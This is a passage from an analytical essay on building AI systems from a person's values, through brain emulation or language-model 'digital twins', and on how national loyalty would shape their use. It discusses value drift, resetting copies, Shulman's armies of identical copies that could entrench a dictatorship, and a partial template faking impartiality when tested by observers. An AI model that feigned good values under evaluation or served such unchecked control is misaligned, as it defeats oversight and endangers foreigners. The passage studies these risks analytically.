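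A less exact emulation could go wrong in subtler ways. Today's fly models keep their connections fixed and so cannot learn. A lasting human emulation would also need the rules by which synapses, the connections between neurons, change with experience. Some of these changes fade within a second, others build up over hours, and the brain grows and prunes connections over days and weeks. The rules determine how the person changes from the state held in the existing connections.

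The effects of ordinary drugs suggest what slightly wrong rules might do to an emulation. Some antidepressants alter how people respond to emotional events, and benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, make it harder to form new memories. An emulation with faulty rules might be like its template on a drug that never wears off. It could still know the national anthem but become colder, more suspicious or more obedient.

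Small errors matter more if they all push the same way. Suppose a fault shifts the emulation's attachment to its country by 0.01 standard deviations a day. If the direction is random each day, the typical shift after a year is about 0.2 standard deviations (0.01 × √365), which nobody would notice. If it is always the same, the shift is 3.65 standard deviations, enough to turn an average citizen into a fanatic or a cosmopolitan.

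Hanson expected that models that were not quite good enough, for instance in simulating how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or attempt suicide. Engineers would at least notice such failures. Mineault and colleagues add that a replica could behave in unintended ways simply because it receives different inputs, much as identical twins can lead very different lives.

There is no particular reason to expect copying errors to make a template more impartial. A fault that halved the emulation's concern for compatriots and foreigners alike would make it more selfish but would not change w, because w is the ratio between the two.

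### How engineers would model a value donor

Researchers today usually model a person by giving a language model a record of that person and asking it to predict their answers to new questions. They call the result a digital twin. To build theirs, Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to each participant for about two hours about their life story and their views on society. They then put the transcript, which averaged about 6,500 words, into the model's prompt and told the model to imitate the person. The most detailed version of the prompt also included the person's survey answers, except those to the questions being tested.

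A government could also use records it already has. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey that asks each person hundreds of questions. They gave each model either a written portrait of the person or the raw list of past questions and answers. When all the information was included, the raw list produced more accurate twins for every model tested. A ministry would apparently do better to keep a donor's own words than an official's summary of them.

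The donor's behaviour is also evidence of w. Suppose an official approved a trade policy that gained compatriots 10 units of welfare and cost foreigners 15. If only welfare mattered to the official, then $10 > 15w$, so w is below about 0.67. If the same official rejected a policy that gained compatriots 10 and cost foreigners 40, then w is above 0.25. Enough decisions of this kind would narrow the range. But officials follow instructions, and a diplomat who fights for fishing quotas may only be doing the job. The model would then learn the ministry's w instead of the donor's.

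### How closely digital twins match their originals

The best twins come fairly close to matching people's political answers. Park and colleagues reran their study with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model from Anthropic. On 67 questions about political attitudes and voting, twins built from interviews and surveys gave the person's own answer 71 percent of the time. Twins built only from demographic facts, such as age, race and party, did so 62 percent of the time, and people repeated their own answers 78 percent of the time two weeks later. The interviews and surveys therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the demographic twins and people's own consistency. The twins inferred most of their answers, because the interviews stated the answer to only 2 percent of the political questions.

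None of those questions measured national pride. The closest were about foreign aid, defence spending and immigration. In an earlier round with GPT-4o, an older model, simulations matched 70 percent of answers on foreign aid, 56 percent on defence spending and 49 percent on immigration. But the simulated answers on aid had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's real answers, compared with 0.60 for immigration. Presumably most participants gave the same answer on aid, so the model could score well by guessing it.

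The most direct test of national attachment gave much worse results. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026) gave two small open models the demographic profiles of people who had answered the European Social Survey in 30 countries, and asked how attached each person was to their country and to Europe. Within countries, the correlation between the models' answers and the real ones ranged from 0.006 to 0.103 depending on the model and prompt, so the models explained about 1 percent of the variation at best. Across all topics, adding the country's name to a bare profile greatly improved the models' ranking of countries, but further personal detail brought no consistent gain. The models were weak and had no interviews to work from, so these results are little guide to what a well-funded project could do with thirty years of a donor's letters.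 They do show that a model with little information about a person falls back on assumptions about that person's country.

Larger models have the same tendency. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared simulated people with real respondents to the World Values Survey. It found that nearly all the combinations of question and country it tested were "over-determined" in two Claude models and a large Llama model, meaning that a simulated person's country determined their answer far more than a real person's does.

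This is a serious problem if a government chose the donor for being unusual. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used digital personas based on Dutch people's earlier survey answers to predict their later ones, and the predictions were worst for people with rare patterns of answers. If the model fills gaps with the national average, the copy of a cosmopolitan Russian donor would be more nationalistic than she is, and the copy of a fanatically loyal Swede would be less nationalistic than the original.

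| Study | What the model knew about each person | Result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, 30 countries | Demographic profile | Correlation of at most 0.10 on national attachment | Five demographic facts typically give 0.21 across all topics |
| Jia and colleagues, Netherlands | Background and earlier answers | 54% exact matches, all topics | 48% with no personal information |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, Germany | Hundreds of survey answers | Answers 79% close on average; best correlation 0.59 | A perfect match counts as 100% |
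| Park and colleagues, United States | Interview and survey | 71% exact matches on politics | 78% for people two weeks later |

The German figure is not comparable with the exact-match figures because it gives partial credit. A twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scores 83 percent.

Digital twins also make people's opinions more consistent with their ideology than they really are. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that conservatism predicted opposition to price regulation more strongly among its twins than among the people they represented. Park and colleagues found the same pattern across many attitudes. The average correlation between a person's attitudes and their ideology was 0.26 for real participants, 0.57 for twins given only demographics, and 0.38 for the most detailed twins. If a general loves his country, votes for the right and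 has always opposed foreign wars, his copy could lose that opposition because it doesn't fit his other views.

The results are weakest on the matter closest to w. In games where participants divided real money with others, the most detailed twins predicted choices no better than assuming that everyone made the average choice. The interviews almost never gave any basis for guessing how a person would play. A twin may therefore predict what a donor says about foreigners but not what the donor would give up for them. These studies also test only prediction. Training a powerful system to pursue what the twin predicts would be a further step, which could fail in its own ways.

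### Whether loyalty lasts in ordinary adults

Adults' political attitudes are usually stable. The psychologists David Sears and Carolyn Funk followed a group of Americans from about age 30 to retirement and found that their basic political leanings mostly persisted. Shorter studies that question the same people repeatedly suggest similar stability. Park and colleagues draw on estimates from the long-running American General Social Survey that separate real change from careless or inconsistent answers. For the middle third of 121 questions, people's underlying positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 over two years.

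Those questions do not cover national attachment, which has fewer long panel studies. But attitudes to race and immigration were among the least reliably measured, with a reliability of 0.57 compared with 0.85 for religious identity. An official who vets a candidate in a single interview could therefore misjudge an attitude that is quite steady.

National attachment can change quickly under threat. American national pride jumped within months of September 11, too fast for younger generations to have replaced older ones, so many individuals must have changed. In Ukraine, the share of people who thought of themselves first as Ukrainian citizens rose from about two thirds just before the Russian invasion of February 2022 to about 85 percent that July. Some of that rise may reflect whom pollsters could still reach, but the rise is too large for that to explain all of it. American pride later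 fell back, which suggests that threat can raise national feeling for years without raising it permanently.

Moving abroad can change a person's loyalties more deeply, especially if their home country has persecuted them. Hans Bethe lost his university post in Germany in 1933 because of his Jewish ancestry. A decade later he was helping the United States design an atomic bomb, a project it had begun because it feared Germany would build one.

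Migrants are unusual, though, and those who take a new citizenship may already have felt at home. Switzerland allows a cleaner test because some towns used to decide naturalisation requests by popular vote. Jens Hainmueller, Dominik Hangartner and Giuseppe Pietrantuono compared immigrants who had narrowly won these votes with those who had narrowly lost. Years later, the winners were better integrated into Swiss politics and society. Since luck largely separated the two groups, citizenship itself probably made the difference. The study suggests that formal membership can build attachment in adults, although taking part in a country's politics is not the same as preferring its people to others.

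Contact with foreigners has mixed effects. Thomas Pettigrew and Linda Tropp combined more than 500 studies and found that people who had more contact with another group tended to be less prejudiced against it, with an average correlation of about −0.21. But Calvert Jones compared American students returning from a semester abroad with others about to go, and found that the returning students felt no greater sense of community with their hosts and had somewhat stronger national feeling. They also saw the host country as less of a threat. A template like these students would stay loyal but be less likely to start a war out of fear.

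Captors have found loyalty hard to change by force. During the Korean War, Chinese captors tried for a long time to convert American prisoners. After the war, more than 4,000 of the prisoners went home and 21 refused. Most of the 21 eventually left China as well.

### What would be different for an emulation

An emulation might never return to its country. This alone need not weaken its loyalty, since Polish national feeling survived 123 years without a Polish state. But Poles in that period still had Polish neighbours and raised Polish children. An emulation would keep its language and memories but lose most of the ways citizens share their country's fortunes. It would not need the country's hospitals, and if a missile destroyed the capital, it might continue running from a backup elsewhere.

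Its owners could replace some of this. Hanson imagined uploads living among familiar-looking trees and houses, or in virtual surroundings of their choice. A government could give a French emulation a virtual Lyon and decide what news arrived there. It would then control the emulation's surroundings more completely than any prison camp has controlled a prisoner's.

An emulation's speed would matter too, although early emulations may well run slower than people. In Hanson's example of a tiny upload that thinks about 260 times faster than a human, twenty years of experience would pass in four weeks. If its attitudes correlated at 0.94 over each two years of experience, as in the American panels, and the changes compounded, the correlation with its original attitudes after twenty years would be about 0.54 (0.94¹⁰). An inspector who came once a month could find a noticeably different mind each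 time. Real attitudes may not drift this way, since people often return to a personal baseline, and four weeks of news would give the emulation few events to react to. But a human compatriot's one-minute answer would seem to it to take more than four hours, so it would probably find its company among other emulations.

An emulation could have many copies. Hanson thought that the copies in some families might be very loyal to one another, while those in other families fought constantly. Shulman gives a reason to expect loyalty: even an emulation that cared only about its own future selves would want them to care about each other, because it cares about all of them. The copies could then matter more to it than the nation does, and an order to delete half of them would put the two loyalties in conflict. Patriotism might still survive if the country were the copies' shared cause. Shulman notes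 that a soldier willing to die for her country once might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her life and commitments.

An emulation's loyalty may also depend on how its owners treat it. A government might run it without pay or rest and test its loyalty with staged betrayals. Hanson observed that someone could torture an upload without leaving any physical evidence. Benedict Arnold, one of the best American generals of the War of Independence, changed sides in 1780 after superiors passed him over for promotion and a court martial reprimanded him, though he also wanted money. Many other mistreated soldiers have stayed loyal, often by blaming particular officials and forgiving the country. A mistreated emulation could stay loyal or change sides, and if it changed sides, it might well favour a foreign power that promised to free it.

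### Resetting copies to a saved state

Shulman proposes a way to stop most of this drift. The owners save the emulation in a state they like, start copies from it, and use psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software until they are confident of the copies' loyalties. They then run each working copy only briefly before deleting it and starting a fresh one from the same saved state, so that no copy has time to change its mind or build up a grievance.

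Resetting copies keeps them from learning much, because an emulation that begins every morning from the same state cannot remember yesterday's negotiations. Shulman proposes saving a new version once a copy has learned what its job requires. But the new version would also preserve any change of values that happened during the learning, and after many such versions the emulation could have drifted as far as one that was never reset. The owners would have to test its loyalty again each time they saved a new version.

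Hanson made a related objection in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that adapt to different tasks become different minds, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A single version used for everything would be worse at each task than a specialist. He also expected that finding and removing differences in values could take a lot of effort, since large organisations have always struggled to keep their members' values aligned. That effort would be a serious burden for a state in a race, which might accept some drift in values in exchange for better engineers.

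The method also depends on copies that accept deletion. Shulman thinks that some people would, either because they regard a nearly identical copy as a continuation of themselves or because they value a cause more than their own survival. In a survey he cites, over a third of philosophers leaned towards thinking that a person survives being destroyed and exactly rebuilt elsewhere, while slightly fewer leaned towards thinking the person dies. A government choosing its template would have another reason to prefer someone intensely devoted to the nation, because that person might agree to the resets.

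Resetting would also preserve loyalties that ought to have changed. Suppose the Soviet Union had scanned a devoted officer in 1985. In 1992 every fresh copy would have woken ready to serve a state that no longer existed. The officer himself would have had years to adjust to the collapse and perhaps become a loyal Russian or Ukrainian, but each copy would have had to decide within hours whom to serve. A template scanned during a crisis would likewise keep its wartime feelings through decades of peace.

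Value donors are easier to keep constant. When Park and colleagues ran their interview-based twins twice, the twins repeated 96 percent of their answers, far more than the people they were based on. But developers replace their models, and GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 gave somewhat different answers when given the same interviews. A software upgrade could therefore change the copied values even if the record of the donor stayed the same.

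### Whether idealised values would still be partial

Resetting treats all change as damage, but designers who aim for a template's idealised values want the changes that would come from learning more and reflecting longer. If reflection removed national partiality, the template's country of origin would hardly matter.

Some national loyalty would probably disappear. People treat foreigners worse partly because they underestimate how much foreigners will cooperate, and better information would correct that. People also give less to those from unfamiliar cultures, and someone who spent a subjective century learning languages and reading other countries' novels would find few cultures unfamiliar. Reflection might also make people more aware that nationality is an accident of birth. A patriotic Pole who realises he would have been just as patriotic about Russia had he been born there may begin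 to doubt that Poland's interests deserve extra weight.

He may also be unmoved. A father knows that he would have loved different children had he married someone else, but he does not love his own any less. If attachment to a country works the same way, it does not rest on a belief that new facts could refute. The survey in which people split money between a compatriot and a foreigner supports this view, since most of those who favoured the compatriot seemed to think it was right. Philosophers who have thought about the question throughout their careers still disagree. Peter Singer argues for impartial concern, while David Miller defends special duties to compatriots.

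A person also reflects using the values they already have. Someone devoted to their country would probably see a course of reading that weakened this devotion as a kind of brainwashing, and might refuse it, while someone who already leaned towards impartiality would welcome it. Two templates could therefore reflect equally carefully and end up further apart than they began.

The evidence on real people is indirect. Graduates have less general national pride than people with little schooling, as one would expect if learning weakened partiality. But universities also attract certain kinds of people and teach them which opinions are respectable. Deliberation experiments provide more direct evidence. In 2019 an event called America in One Room brought 523 voters together for a long weekend of balanced briefings and moderated discussion. Among the Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants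 return home before applying to come legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. Attitudes towards outsiders can evidently change a lot in a few days of discussion. However, these outsiders already lived in the United States, and people who change their minds about immigrants may still be unwilling to sacrifice their compatriots' interests for strangers abroad.

Emulation would allow better experiments than a value donor would. Researchers could give many copies of one person different educations and see whether their values converged. If nearly all the copies ended with a w close to 1, this would be good evidence that the template's partiality had rested on ignorance. If the copies ended with widely different values, "idealised values" would not pick out one set of values, and whoever designed the education would in effect be choosing among them. With a value donor, researchers could only ask a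 model to predict what the donor would think after long reflection. The prediction would rest on a twin that already exaggerates nationality and makes opinions too consistent, so its errors could grow with every step of imagined reflection.

Reflection seems likely to reduce most people's partiality without reliably removing it. If w rose from 0.6 to 0.8, that would be a real improvement for foreigners, but the template would still favour one country. A government that had selected the template for loyalty would have little reason to allow even that much change. It could control what the template read, or stop the reflection once it disliked the answers.

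## What a loyal template does with great power, and how rivals respond

Great power can turn even a mild preference for compatriots into serious harm to foreigners. A small model with illustrative numbers shows how.

Suppose the template comes from a country of 330 million people, roughly the size of the United States, and the world's other 7.87 billion people are foreigners. A policy would give each compatriot 1 unit of welfare and cost each foreigner 0.1. Compatriots gain 330 million units in total but foreigners lose 787 million, so the world as a whole loses 457 million. An impartial template would refuse. A partial one counts only part of the foreign loss, so it accepts if

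$$330 > 787w, \quad \text{that is, if } w < 0.42$$

A template with a w of 0.6, about what the money-splitting survey implied for the average person, would reject this policy. It would still accept some policies that leave the world worse off, because it tolerates up to $1/w$ (about 1.7) units of harm abroad for each unit of benefit at home. With a w of 0.01, it would tolerate up to 100 units.

A template from a small country is not necessarily safer. On the same terms, a Norwegian template would accept the policy only if its w were below about 0.007, because so few people would benefit. But a policy could give each Norwegian far more than 1 unit, since the gains would be split among fewer people.

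Foreigners can normally protect themselves by retaliating. If they responded to the original policy with sanctions that took 0.5 units from each compatriot, the gain would halve to 165 million, and the template would accept the policy only with a w below 0.21. If the sanctions took 1 unit or more, even a template with a w of 0 would refuse, out of concern for its own side. A system too powerful for anyone to punish doesn't have that reason to hold back. Its values may be the same as when it was weak, but foreigners now depend on its w and any moral rules it follows for protection.

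### Dividing the world's wealth

A template with enough power could decide how much of the world's wealth each country gets. If it divides a fixed stock of wealth among all 8.2 billion people, the result depends on how much someone who already has plenty benefits from more.

If welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, as in the calculation behind the 0.6 estimate, an extra dollar does less good the richer a person is. The template then gives each compatriot $1/w$ times as much as each foreigner, or 1.67 times as much when w is 0.6. If welfare is linear in wealth, an extra dollar does the same good regardless of the recipient's wealth, so the template always values a dollar for a foreigner at w times a dollar for a compatriot. It therefore gives compatriots everything whenever w is below 1.

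| w | Compatriot, logarithmic | Foreigner, logarithmic | Foreigner, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.01 equal shares | over 99.9% of an equal share | nothing |
| 0.6 | 1.6 equal shares | 97% | nothing |
| 0.1 | 7.3 equal shares | 73% | nothing |
| 0.01 | 20 equal shares | 20% | nothing |

Compatriots are only 4 percent of the world's population, so in the logarithmic case the template can favour them generously without leaving everyone else much worse off. Foreigners should therefore worry less about whether w is 0.99 or 0.6 than about whether the template ever thinks its compatriots have enough.

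Other cases fall between the logarithmic and the linear. If the value of an extra dollar falls as $1/x^{\eta}$, a compatriot gets $(1/w)^{1/\eta}$ times as much as a foreigner. The logarithmic case is $\eta = 1$, and the linear case is the limit as $\eta$ approaches 0. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.6$, a compatriot gets about 165 times as much.

One person's comfort plausibly grows roughly with the logarithm of their resources, since a second house adds less than the first. But some national aims have no natural limit. A template that wanted as many Brazilians as possible to live good lives could always use more resources, because twice the resources would support twice as many people. An emulation that counted its own copies as compatriots could turn any amount of computing power into more compatriots. And a template that wanted its country to stay ahead might keep wealth from foreigners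 even if nobody at home had any use for it.

A loyalty test would probably miss this. Many people in the survey split the money equally, which nobody with linear values and a w below 1 would have done, but the same people might treat a planet differently from $1,000. Economic growth would not solve the problem either. If AI made the world ten times richer, a template with logarithmic values and a w of 0.6 would give foreigners nearly ten times today's equal share, but a template with linear values would still give them nothing.

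### An army copied from one person

Rulers normally need soldiers, officials and police officers to carry out their decisions, and these people can refuse. Shulman argued in 2010 that emulation could remove much of this check. His argument is about "superorganisms", his term for groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for shared aims.

Replacing working copies of an emulation with fresh ones would prevent drift, and would also raise productivity if the owners had saved the emulation when it was rested and concentrating well. The owners could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best student and delete the rest. Emulations that accepted this treatment would be much more productive than those that wanted to survive, and would drive them out of the market. Shulman thought the economy of a country that allowed this might double every few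 weeks, which could soon give it most of the world's economic and military power. Other countries would have to drop any bans of their own or risk being at that country's mercy.

The same method could produce a government, with billions of copies of one tested emulation staffing "an ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". There could be enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. Shulman wrote that such a force could keep anyone from building weapons of mass destruction or protect a liberal constitution, but that it could also maintain a dictatorship forever.

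Shulman gives the example of two powers with weapons so destructive that whichever strikes first destroys the other completely, but loses 90 percent of its own inhabitants to retaliation. People who care about their own survival would not attack, because each would face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism might attack, because it could replace its lost members once it had used the spoils of the war to build new hardware.

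Under the earlier rule, a patriot carries out an order if $B > C + wH$. The superorganism's own losses $C$ are close to zero, so concern for the enemy's population, $wH$, is the main restraint left. But $C is this small only because every inhabitant of Shulman's attacking power is a copy that can be restored. A template devoted to 330 million living Americans would lose 297 million of them in such a war, with no way to bring them back, and would presumably refuse. The danger is greater if the template's loyalty has shifted to its own copies, or to the nation as an idea that any survivors could carry on.

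Such an army would also be very expensive on today's hardware. Each emulation would need at least 12,500 chips, which would cost about $220 million a year if a chip rents for $2 an hour. A million soldiers would therefore cost more than the world economy produces. A trained AI system with a donor's values would probably be far cheaper to run, and its copies would also start with identical values. Shulman wrote only about emulations, but his argument about a uniform army seems to apply to these systems too, and probably sooner.

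Hanson was not persuaded, pointing out in *Shulman On Superorgs* that values get harder to align as a group grows. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a species do, and the members of a team more closely than those of a nation. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly, because they can misunderstand one another or get in each other's way. And since evolution has already fitted human minds for loyal teams, Hanson suspects that making them more loyal would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

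Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Farmers have long faced starvation if their land did not produce enough, and they accepted this without needing to share values with their competitors. An emulation could agree before its creation to end its life when it could no longer pay for its computing. Society would need property rights in any case, to stop one family of copies from robbing or enslaving another. Hanson grants that copies trained for the same work could cooperate a bit more easily, so organisations might grow somewhat larger, but he sees no reason to expect one the size of a civilisation.

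These objections are strong against the idea that a superorganism would take over the whole economy, but weaker against the idea that a government would use one as a reliable army. Somebody has to enforce contracts and property rights, and if copies of one person staff the police and the courts, those copies decide whose rights are enforced. A government could also accept unimaginative guards and leave research to a greater variety of minds. Hanson's point about innovation matters more if the country has a serious rival, because an army that never learns anything new may lose.

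### What a rival stands to lose

A foreign government that expects such a system has to consider how bad losing to it would be. The lower the template's w, the worse losing would be, and the greater the risks worth taking to avoid it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) illustrates this with an example. The United States is about to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it in a way that threatens human survival. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. A government that cares only about national survival might regard domination by China as no better than extinction. It would then go ahead, because the 10 percent risk of losing control is smaller than the 20 percent risk of China building superintelligence.

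The answer changes if losing to China is not that bad. Suppose China's project also has a 10 percent chance of losing control, and that life under a Chinese system that stays under control is $d$ times as bad as extinction. Ignoring any benefits of winning, the United States should go ahead only if

$$0.2\,(0.1 + 0.9d) > 0.1, \quad \text{that is, if } d > 0.44$$

A Chinese template that gave Americans a $w$ of 0.8 would probably keep $d$ well below that line, but one that gave them 0.01 might not. Katzke and Futerman do not discuss templates, so extending their work to them is an inference.

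*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how the same fear leads teams to neglect safety. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, $1 - e$ if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. The quantity $e$, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

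If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

up to a maximum of 1, where $n$ is the number of teams and $\mu$ is the range over which capability varies. More enmity therefore means less safety. The simplest way to bring in the template is to set $e = 1 - w$, so that losing to an impartial system costs nothing and losing to one with a w of 0 is as bad as a disaster. The model does not contain this link. With two teams, $\mu = 1$ and the same w on both sides, the formulas give these risks:

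| w of both templates | Risk of disaster if nobody knows the teams' capabilities | Risk if both teams know them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0% | 19% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 35% |
| 0.4 | 17% | 48% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 59% |
| 0 | 50% | 67% |

Knowing how close rivals are makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees one close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. The exact percentages mean little, but in both columns risk rises as w falls, except where the risk is already zero.

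Setting $e = 1 - w$ is crude because it ignores how the template would divide wealth. If a template with a w of 0.6 has logarithmic values, foreigners keep 97 percent of an equal share, so losing to it would hardly be a material disaster and $e$ should be much lower than 0.4. If it has linear values, foreigners get nothing and $e$ should be close to 1. A rival that could learn only one fact about the template would therefore benefit more from knowing which kind of values it has than from knowing w.

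*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when two states would choose to pause. A state that races accepts a 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth $1 - W$, where capital $W$ is the winner's advantage and partly reflects hostility. A disaster leaves both states with $-C$. For two evenly matched states that are fairly sure superintelligence is possible, the paper's formulas imply that a mutual pause can hold only if $C$ is at least about 1.6 when $W$ is 1, but can hold with a $C$ of only 0.04 when $W$ is 0.4. A template with a higher w would presumably lower $W$, making a pause easier to sustain.

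Even then, each state might race because it expects the other to. Under the same formulas, a state would pause regardless of its rival's choice only if $C$ was above about 8.9 when $W$ is 1, or 2.9 when $W$ is 0.4.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In a nuclear standoff, waiting keeps the peace, so states have more reason not to strike first when war would be more destructive. In the paper's model of an AI race, a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk of catastrophe, because its rival can cause the same one, so the severity of the catastrophe has no effect on when states deploy their systems. The disagreement with Roussel and colleagues is over whether one state's restraint makes anybody safer. If it does not, fear of disaster cannot stop the race, and making defeat less terrible may be one of the few things that could.

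### Spying, sabotage and war

A rival could also try to steal the technology. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger from emulation depends heavily on computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing power, but is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that power is easy to steal. A government that broke into a foreign data centre could run thousands of its own loyal copies on the victim's machines.

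Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to openness. Publishing the technology would make it safer if the computers that run emulations are secure, but could make it more dangerous otherwise. They also think emulation would be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow, because its effects would be more gradual. Rival governments would have more time to adjust before anyone had an army of copies.

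A stolen emulation would be hard to use because it would start out loyal to the country it came from. But the thief could still run it to predict how the original would act in a crisis, or to test how much it cared about the thief's own citizens. A stolen value-donor system might be easier to use, because engineers could retrain it on a donor of their own. None of this comes from Eckersley and Sandberg, but it suggests that national loyalty would protect an emulation from misuse better than it would protect a trained system.

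Good security may also provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals will keep pace with an American project if spies can get into it, and may attack it if spies cannot. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise predicts that states that fear subservience will consider sabotage and military strikes. They might see a limited attack as less risky than waiting, especially if they used cyber weapons or conventional missiles and hoped to avoid nuclear retaliation.

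There are good reasons to doubt that rivals would go to war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* points out that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would have reliable intelligence about the other's progress, and there is no obvious time to strike. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so be less likely to fight over it. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

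Specialists disagree about how much power would be at stake. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) presents differing views on whether advanced AI would overturn the nuclear balance or mainly give more actors destructive capabilities. If nuclear deterrence survives, foreigners can still retaliate, so even a template with a very low w would have to take their interests into account.

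*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* estimates that the probability of war is low, but finds that states would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to stop someone else from getting one. The country with the loyal template could therefore be more likely to attack than its rivals. In that case, w would directly affect the decision to attack, because a template with a low w would give little weight to the foreigners it killed.

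It is unclear whether the United States and China are racing. Rendall and colleagues see little public evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and think that American talk of a race could provoke one. Others disagree. Roussel and colleagues mention a critic of a moratorium who points to Alibaba chief executive Eddie Wu's plans for superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. If China is still undecided, an American decision to copy a fiercely patriotic general could help persuade it to race.

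### Whether rivals would care about the template's values

One could object that rivals would fear whoever controls such a system, whatever its template's values. Katzke and Futerman's argument for why a rival might attack requires only that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states want to survive, with no mention of values. On this view, a Chinese general would be just as alarmed by an American superintelligence modelled on a gentle cosmopolitan as by one modelled on a nationalist.

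Governments consider intentions as well as capabilities. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. But Americans are reassured by decades of alliance with the British state. American officials don't check how much the officers on British submarines care about foreigners, because they expect those officers to follow orders.

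How much the template matters therefore depends on who is in charge. If the emulation does whatever its government wants, its w hardly matters, and rivals are right to study the government. If it can refuse orders, a high w protects foreigners from the worst orders. If it runs the state, or if its copies staff the army and could overthrow the government, w matters a great deal. The objection is strongest against a template chosen for obedience, which many governments would want.

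Rivals may also misjudge who controls an emulation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research showing that Chinese military researchers, reacting to Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Rivals could easily suspect the same of an emulation that really was independent of its government.

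### Proving w to an adversary

If a government chose an impartial template and wanted its rivals to know, it would have to overcome two problems. Patell and Guest describe both in their study of how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. First, good behaviour today is weak evidence of how a state would behave with overwhelming power. Second, intentions change, because new leaders take office and existing leaders change their minds.

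An emulation could make changing intentions less of a problem. If its owners regularly reset it to a saved state, its values might stay the same through many elections, and rivals could find it more dependable than a succession of presidents. However, the government could replace the saved state. One option Patell and Guest list is to write respect for sovereignty into the specification for how an AI system should behave. Rivals would have to trust that specification in much the same way as the saved state.

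Testing the template in front of foreign observers would not prove that it is impartial, because a fierce patriot would have an excellent reason to fake impartiality for the country's sake. Suppose rivals think there is a 50 percent chance that the template is impartial. If every impartial template passes the test and 80 percent of partial ones fake it successfully, a pass raises their estimate only to about 56 percent. Experiments on copies that do not know they are being watched would be harder to fake, but the observers would also have to confirm that the copy in the laboratory matched the ones in every data centre.

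Patell and Guest point out that a state may not need to provide complete proof. A rival might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would abuse it. If the rival puts the chances of these three things at 50, 50 and 60 percent, it sees a 15 percent risk of destruction. Evidence about the template that lowered the last figure to 30 percent would halve the overall risk to 7.5 percent, and a government that would go to war over a 10 percent risk would then hold back.

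Some friendly gestures provide very little evidence about w. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing AI safety research, as the United States once told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think this would signal a wish to cooperate. But no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even a government with no concern for foreigners would have reason to share.

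Stronger evidence requires letting the rival look inside the project, which governments are reluctant to do. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's defences. Katzke and Futerman are hopeful about a ban on building superintelligence, since inspectors could look for enormous data centres. But measuring w would require access to the emulation itself, which is probably the country's most valuable secret. Even the joint inspection teams Shulman proposed, made up of copies from both countries, would need some such access.

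Openness could also make the race more dangerous, depending on what each side believed beforehand. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if both sides believe that w is 0.2 and know nothing about capabilities, the risk of disaster is 38 percent. An inspection that proved w was 0.8 but also revealed each side's capabilities would halve the risk to 19 percent. If both sides had instead believed that w was 0.6, the same inspection would raise the risk from zero to 19 percent.

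## Whether favouring one's own country is a fault in a template

Every w below 1 disadvantages foreigners, but that alone does not make it a moral fault. Few people would blame a mother for paying for her daughter's piano lessons when the money could have vaccinated other people's children, but most would blame an employer who favours applicants of his own race. In *The justification of national partiality*, the philosopher Thomas Hurka asks whether favouring one's nation is more like favouring one's family or one's race.

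If favouring one's own country is like favouring one's race, a project should look for a template with a w of 1, but if it is more like favouring one's family, such a template might lack something good. The philosophers who have argued about this had citizens and governments in mind, so one can only infer how their views apply to a copied mind.

### The accident of birth

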